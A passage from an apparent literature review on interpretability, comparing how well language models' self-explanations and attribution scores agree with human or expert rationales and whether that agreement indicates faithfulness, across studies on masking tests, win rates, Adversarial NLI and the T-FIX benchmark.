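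Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, found self-explanations more faithful than attributions, contrary to Fayyaz and colleagues. They tested four models on classifying film reviews and detecting signs of forced labour in news articles. Masking the words in self-explanations affected the models' confidence at least as much as masking human highlights did, particularly when the researchers masked only the first few words.

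Several choices in the method may explain the different result. Brandl and Eberle considered only correct answers, where a human-like explanation is most likely to fit. They also sorted the words in each self-explanation by how much masking them changed the output, and the advantage was much smaller when they masked the same words in random order. The attribution methods used their own order. Their top-scoring words often included formatting marks in the prompt, which a model needs to process the text but which carry little information about the news article.

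Their study also contains evidence that explanations can be faithful even when they agree little with human highlights. For one sign of forced labour, the abuse of vulnerable workers, agreement between self-explanations and human highlights was only 0.12 to 0.17 (Cohen's kappa), yet masking words from the self-explanations strongly affected the models' answers. In a long article, a model can find relevant evidence in many places that annotators did not mark.

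### Testing single examples

If agreement with people were a good sign of faithfulness, a model's more human-like explanations would also be more faithful. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, looked for this pattern on e-SNLI. They kept only the top-scoring 20% of words in each input and measured how much of the model's original confidence remained, then repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections that preserved less confidence than its top-scoring words did.

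Win rate and overlap with human highlights were almost uncorrelated in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral (correlations between −0.04 and 0.04, with about 400 examples per model). Each correlation covers a single model, so differences in size or overall ability between models could not create or hide a relationship. This makes the correlations more direct evidence than the trend across model sizes.

The result does not rule out a weak relationship, because samples of this size have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 and would often miss a smaller one. The win rate may also be a poor measure of faithfulness. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the unselected words with words from other texts instead of deleting them, the win rate for Llama 3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI fell from 86.4%, much better than chance, to 42.6%, worse than chance. If win rates depend this much on how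 researchers remove words, they could hide a real link between agreement and faithfulness.

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how closely explanations agreed with people by adding a training loss that pulls attention towards words that experts had highlighted. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect biased sentences in the news, with and without this loss. To measure faithfulness, they masked the experts' words, restored the original activity of a few attention heads and recorded how much of the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences returned.

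Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy, agreement and this form of faithfulness are different aspects of a model and need to be evaluated separately. Their measure of faithfulness shows whether a small part of the network carries the information in the experts' words, but it doesn't test whether any particular attention-based explanation is accurate. It is therefore only indirect evidence about human-like explanations.

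### What people expect models to do

The human explanations in most of these studies justify the correct label. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2021) used explanations that also covered a model's mistakes. Annotators for Adversarial NLI, a natural language inference dataset, wrote hypotheses to mislead a model. When they succeeded, they explained why the correct label was right and why they thought the model had got it wrong.

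The researchers turned these explanations into word scores in three ways. The simplest was to check which input words the explanation repeated. For 60 examples, three of the researchers also marked the words that they believed each annotator considered important. Prasad and colleagues then correlated these scores with integrated gradients for eight models and subtracted the correlation they got with an explanation of a different example. A model that always gave high scores to words in certain positions would therefore gain nothing. These are the results for the 60 examples, with each model's accuracy on the wider dataset:

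| Model | Match with human explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 0.39 | 48.0% |
| BERT, large | 0.27 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.31 | 50.5% |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.21 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA, base | 0.33 | 52.3% |
| ELECTRA, large | 0.20 | 58.1% |
| Recurrent network | 0.29 | 40.0% |
| Bag of words (ignores word order) | 0.04 | 35.8% |

In all three model families, the larger model was more accurate, but its explanations matched people's less well. The correlation between accuracy and this match was 0.42 across all the models, but −0.04 without the bag-of-words model, which did badly on both.

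The size trend is the opposite of the one in the 2026 study, but the two are not directly comparable. Prasad and colleagues examined only wrong answers, and a reason for the correct label is unlikely to describe how a model reached a wrong one. The human explanations also mix reasons for the correct label with guesses about the model's mistake. The researchers assume, without testing it, that integrated gradients accurately show what each model used. If that is true, their scores measure how faithful the human explanations were to the models, and even the best match was modest.

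*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scores explanations on whether they cite what an expert would consider important. The benchmark covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each task, a language model drafted a list of criteria from the literature and one expert revised it. GPT-4o splits each explanation into separate claims, removes those that are unsupported or irrelevant, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim gets 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. Removed claims also get 0.

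For example, a model might explain its prediction that a patient will develop sepsis by citing the patient's age of 37, high glucose, low blood pressure and distressed appearance. Experts consider low blood pressure and an age over 65 important. If GPT-4o rates the blood pressure as a complete match and the age as a partial one, the explanation scores (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.38. Average scores for GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 0.21 to 0.73, depending on the task and prompt. Prompting for more elaborate reasoning did not consistently raise the scores.

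Havaldar and colleagues distinguish agreement with experts from faithfulness, which they do not test. But they describe a high agreement score as a sign that a model "thinks like an expert". They also find only a weak overall relationship between these scores and accuracy, and infer that high-performing models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. Both inferences depend on the explanations being faithful.
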